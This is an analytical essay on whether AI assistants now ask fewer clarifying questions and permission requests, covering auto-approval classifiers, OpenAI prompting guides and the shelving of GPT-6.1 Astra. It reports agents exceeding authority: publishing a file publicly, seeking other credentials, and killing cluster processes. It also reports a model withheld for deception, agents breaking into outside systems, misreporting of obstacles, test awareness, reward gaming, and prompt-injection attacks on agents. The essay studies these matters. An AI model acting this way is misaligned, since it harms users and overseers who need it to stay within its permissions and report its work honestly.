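A stronger version of the commercial argument is that no company can profitably offer an honest chatbot. In 2025, the journal *Science* ran a news article about Kalai and colleagues' proposal to stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know* reposts part of it, including a remark by Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, that "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product". The worry is that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" too often, users would look for answers elsewhere, which could seriously hurt a company that still needs to attract users and make a profit. A summary of the *Science* article by the radio station KRWG (2026) even predicts that users would quickly switch to a product that gave them a definite but wrong answer.

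This could be true of some users, especially those who can't tell that the rival's answer is wrong. But neither text gives data on how many people would leave, or after how many admissions of doubt. People may also leave a product whose confident answers keep turning out to be false.

If the main benchmarks gave credit for admitting uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, a company could release a more honest model without falling in the rankings, but its users could still leave. The Decoder reports early results suggesting that models are getting better at showing uncertainty and at declining when they can't answer confidently. This should help if it means they decline fewer questions they could have answered correctly, but the results don't show how users react to the remaining refusals.

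Hao Peng of the University of Illinois thinks that even models trained to say "I don't know" are likely to game the reward system, according to KRWG. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits is a similar problem, and users would reasonably be annoyed by it.

Xing's argument is much weaker when applied to clarifying questions. A user who is told "I don't know" has nothing to lose by trying another chatbot, but one who is asked whether to include the server copies can answer in a few seconds, probably faster than opening a rival product and repeating the request. Users would have a reason to switch if the questions were frequent or pointless, or if the rival usually guessed correctly.

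No company seems to have published an experiment showing that clarifying questions reduce use. Intercom's claims about resolution rates suggest the opposite, but Intercom was promoting a new feature and had an incentive to publish good results. A company that found its questions were driving users away could remove them without publishing the finding, so the lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that questions don't reduce use.

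## Whether developers have cut back on asking, and why

Developers have cut back on permission requests. Anthropic has gone from asking before every command to letting software approve most of them, and OpenAI offers something similar. It is harder to tell whether assistants also ask fewer clarifying questions, because neither company seems to have published how often its models asked before and after an update. OpenAI's advice to developers has moved towards having models make assumptions and continue, except where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

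### From a prompt for every command to a software check

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and presented automatic approval as an option. On 14 August, automatic approval became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week, on the same plans. The October change probably affects many people who don't write software, but the safety figures Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code.

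Under automatic approval, a classifier checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

Some permission requests remain, but they now tend to appear after something has looked wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the software prompted the user to decide what to do next. Under the old default, the user would also have seen a prompt for that command, but among dozens of prompts for harmless commands.

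At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. We can't tell how many of those blocks led to a question, because Claude may have found another route without asking the user. That is fine if the new route is harmless, but the user may never learn there was a doubt.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. But OpenAI at one point opted out of automatic approval for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as an extra precaution, according to Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac.

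### Instructions to assume and carry on

OpenAI's guides suggest instructions that developers can give its models. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested telling GPT-5.2 to respond to an ambiguous question by asking up to three precise questions or by presenting two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. An example instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells the model to favour making progress over asking for clarification once a request is clear enough to attempt, and to ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk.

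For GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, OpenAI suggests that the model make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and keep working. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts limit questions to large changes in the task's scope, obstacles the model can't get past and choices that belong to the user. They also tell the model to consult the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible.

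The last column below is a guess at what each instruction would mean for the programmer who wants old branches cleaned up.

| Guide | If the request is unclear | With the old branches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Ask one to three questions, or set out two or three readings | Asks which branches count as old and whether to include the server |
| GPT-5.5 | Ask only if the answer matters or a mistake is risky | Asks about the server |
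| GPT-6.2 | Make a reversible assumption and state it | Archives merged local branches, says so, and checks before deleting anything on the server |

The number of questions falls from row to row, but the question about the server remains in some form. Developers who follow these instructions in full get something close to selective clarification.

However, the guides don't clearly show a trend, because OpenAI offered each text for a different purpose. The GPT-5.2 text was a remedy for overconfident answers, the GPT-5.5 text was an example personality for a task-focused assistant, and the GPT-6.2 text was for long pieces of work. A developer building a chatbot today could still reasonably use the oldest of the three.

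OpenAI also warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal. Its suggested prompt tells the model to do the work rather than stop after describing what it could do or offering to do it. OpenAI had already advised developers using GPT-5.5 for coding to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help. This leaves much of the decision to developers. A developer who copied the line about not stopping but left out the one about irreversible actions would also remove the most useful questions.

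A text hosted on Mintlify, apparently a leaked system prompt for GPT-5.2, contains a stricter instruction. It forbids clarifying questions and requests for confirmation when a task is complex, hard or heavy, or when the model is running out of time. The model should deliver partial work rather than ask any question, "no matter how small". OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the text is genuine. If it is genuine, the instruction rules out questions on some of the tasks where the model is most likely to guess wrong.

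But according to the surrounding lines, the model can't deliver anything later and has to do the work in its current reply. So the instruction may have been meant to stop the model from promising work it would never do, and clarifying questions may have been forbidden because they also put work off. A wrong guess also does less harm in a chat, where the user can read the answer before using it, than on a shared server.

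### What the companies say in principle

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both allow clarifying questions. The 2025 *Model Spec* encourages them when a person is talking to the model, and discourages them when another program will process the output, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful. Anthropic's 2026 constitution favours asking when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it says Claude should avoid waiting idly, for example by asking a question while continuing to work, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

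OpenAI's guidance on when to ask depends first on whether someone is there to answer, while Anthropic's depends first on what the action could do. A coding agent running overnight is a hard case for OpenAI's approach because a person will read the result, but not for several hours. In practice, the exceptions make the two documents' guidance similar. Neither gives a threshold for asking, such as how likely a wrong guess has to be, so a model could ask half as many questions as its predecessor and still comply.

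### Products that ask first

Some products ask more than an ordinary chatbot does. At its launch in February 2025, OpenAI's deep research tool typically asked a few questions before starting a report that could take up to half an hour. Google's Gemini Deep Research, launched two months earlier, showed the user a research plan to change or approve before it began. Claude Code also has a planning mode, and it asks for clarification as needed even with automatic approval on, according to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT.

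Asking a few questions at the start makes sense for such tools, because a misunderstanding would waste the whole run and the user is still there to answer. When users pay a flat subscription, avoiding wasted runs also saves the company computing costs.

OpenAI also describes how developers can let GPT-6.2 ask a question without stopping work. The model sends the question through a tool, then continues with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. Developers have to build this tool themselves, so not every product will have it.

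This kind of tool could make many more questions worth asking. In the earlier example of the branches, a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to repair, a question takes 2 minutes, and the answer has a 90% chance of preventing the error. If waiting for the answer also delays someone by ten minutes, a question is worthwhile only when the guess has more than a 44% chance of being wrong. If the agent can keep working, the threshold drops to about 7%. If a developer added the tool but left the model's habits unchanged, the model would ask too few questions by this standard.

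### Four explanations

*Commercial pressure* partly explains the move to automatic approval, by Anthropic's account. The company says it wanted to balance users' desire not to be interrupted against the need to avoid harmful actions, and it advertises longer unattended work and higher output. It had also seen that users were already weakening the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

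That is good evidence for the third premise, that developers respond to the signals, at least for permission requests. But automatic approval suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, so some users who switched to it, like the engineers at Gusto, may have gained protection.

*Better guesses* by more capable models could reduce clarifying questions without any pressure on developers. GPT-5.5 skipped most of the necessary questions on one coding benchmark, yet its programs passed nearly as many checks as programs from a method that asked more. This explanation fits the change in OpenAI's guides fairly well. It fits the end of routine permission requests less well, because the old default asked permission for every command no matter how good the model was.

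Still, better models may have made the change seem safe. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed, and never in 720 attempts with automatic approval on, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the automatic check added much more protection there. The test covered only deliberate attacks, and a model that resists them may still misunderstand an honest request.

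The third explanation is that *repeated approvals give little protection*. Paid testers stopped a planted command at a low rate, and Anthropic also reports how the testers and the classifier did on the same 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937, and the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943.

This is a strong reason to stop asking about every command, but it doesn't settle what to keep asking about. Anthropic could have kept a small number of requests in plain language, like those that people handled better in Yan's study. It says that users should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, but relies on them to remember. If commercial pressure affected the August decision, it may have influenced the choice between keeping a few requests and relying on users' memory, since either would have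 reduced the number of ineffective prompts.

The last explanation is *substitution*, in which software takes over the check. It overlaps with the third, since Anthropic used the testers' poor results to argue for its classifier. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of these artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Willison doubts that any automatic check could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data, though a tired programmer would probably approve that too.

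A classifier can recognise that deleting forty branches is destructive, but it has no way to detect that a client rang this morning and wants one of them back. If deference means leaving a decision to a responsible person, replacing that person with a classifier reduces deference even when it prevents more harm. Administrators can restore some deference by writing rules in advance, such as actions the classifier must always refuse, but only for cases they anticipate.

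### What would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about the questions that matter most. Those are the ones where the agent would probably guess wrong, a mistake would be serious, and the user knows something the agent can't look up.

| If the main cause is | Those questions should | We should also see |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Become rarer, unless mistakes drive customers away | The largest cuts where users complain most |
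| Better guesses | Remain | Fewer wrong guesses |
| Approvals that protect little | Remain | Plan approvals and other prompts that people do read remain too |
| Automated checks | Become rarer only for harms the software can detect | Requests return when the check is off |

A researcher could give two versions of an agent the same 400 tasks, in four groups of 100. In the invented results below, each update cuts the number of tasks on which the agent asks a question from 170 to 110.

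| Tasks with a question, out of 100 | Before | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess probably right, mistake minor | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Guess probably right, mistake serious | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Guess probably wrong, mistake minor | 40 | 10 | 28 |
| Guess probably wrong, mistake serious | 80 | 78 | 48 |

A company that looked only at the number of questions would see no difference between the updates. Update A mostly removes questions about details such as bold type, and its users are probably better off. Update B removes questions from every group, including 32 from the tasks where they were most useful. That pattern would support the fourth premise.

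The researcher would have to write tasks whose answers better models couldn't find without asking. For the branches, the client's wish to have the old version back could appear only in the simulated user's instructions. The test should also count requests that the agent sends after an automatic check blocks it, since those may replace some of the questions it no longer asks. Update B alone wouldn't prove commercial pressure, because training could cause the same pattern by accident. To prove it, we would need to know what the company was trying to improve, or to find that it saw the agent had stopped asking some questions and released the update anyway.

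Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for successive versions of a commercial assistant. Even the direction of change between versions can be unclear. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both could be right, because a model can respect boundaries more often in ordinary work and less often in a particular kind of cyber test.

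### Costly mistakes, cautious buyers and the law

Developers also have reasons to keep useful questions. Anthropic uses Claude Code for its own work, so it is affected by the agent's mistakes. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of software running on a cluster of computers) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs, but the classifier stopped it. Nearly losing that much work gives a company a strong reason to prevent bad guesses, although it may do so with software rather than by having the agent ask.

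The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also wanted limits. In more than half of their responses about what would make them give agents more autonomy, they called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Some 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what agents could access. Only 20% logged or audited what the agents did, so developers who want to observe agents don't always keep records.

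These are mostly users, and the people who buy software for companies may want something else. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers who accepted less autonomy for AI when they were responsible for the outcome. Employers are responsible for a great deal, so they might be more cautious than their staff. Anthropic left automatic approval off by default for Enterprise customers in August to give administrators time to review it. But Garner Health turned it on by default for all 550 of its employees, so some buyers evidently prefer an automatic check that covers everyone over approvals that depend on each person's attention.

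Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

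Article 14 will probably have little effect on how often assistants ask. Most coding agents and chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the Act, and the article doesn't require a system to ask its user anything. An agent that sorts job applications could comply without asking any clarifying questions if a recruiter can understand and reject its decisions and stop the system. But a company that relied on a recruiter to approve hundreds of decisions a day might struggle to show that the oversight was effective, so the Act could encourage fewer and better requests for approval.

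### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets summarised it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used external tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

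In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It had improved on what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles.

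This comes closest to a real example of the fourth premise. Users dislike an agent that gives up halfway, and OpenAI had made its agent more persistent. If training rewards an agent for finishing despite obstacles, and a missing permission is one of those obstacles, the agent may also learn to get around permissions. The agent in Anthropic's incident log did much the same when it looked for other credentials after a login error.

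But OpenAI hasn't shown that the extra persistence caused the other failures. Both could result from some other change in training, and OpenAI said it would investigate. The press accounts give no figures for how often the model exceeded its authority or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. The failures also concern permission, so they are weak evidence about whether the model asked fewer clarifying questions.

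The decision is evidence against the commercial argument's conclusion. OpenAI cancelled a planned release while competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers, and cited lack of deference as one of its reasons. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to keep the same base model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

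We can't tell whether OpenAI would have withheld the model only for failing to ask. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and other outside systems, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. A release that led to another break-in could have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay. Under less scrutiny, OpenAI might have released a model that was honest but too quick to act.

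### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, so the company did make a commercial sacrifice, though a short one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*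 (2026).

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably helped if it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope and GPT-6.2 Astra is about the same as GPT-6 Astra. This is an inference, because OpenAI compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra and not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi also points out that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested, which makes similar scores less reassuring.

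OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it communicated poorly with users, yet released GPT-6.2 with a related fault. OpenAI may have judged the new fault less serious or been less willing to delay a second time. The fault weakens the approach that OpenAI now recommends, in which the model makes a reversible assumption, states it and carries on. If the coding agent archives the old branches but fails to save copies of three of them, and leaves this out of its report, the programmer has no reason to look for the missing copies until somebody needs one.
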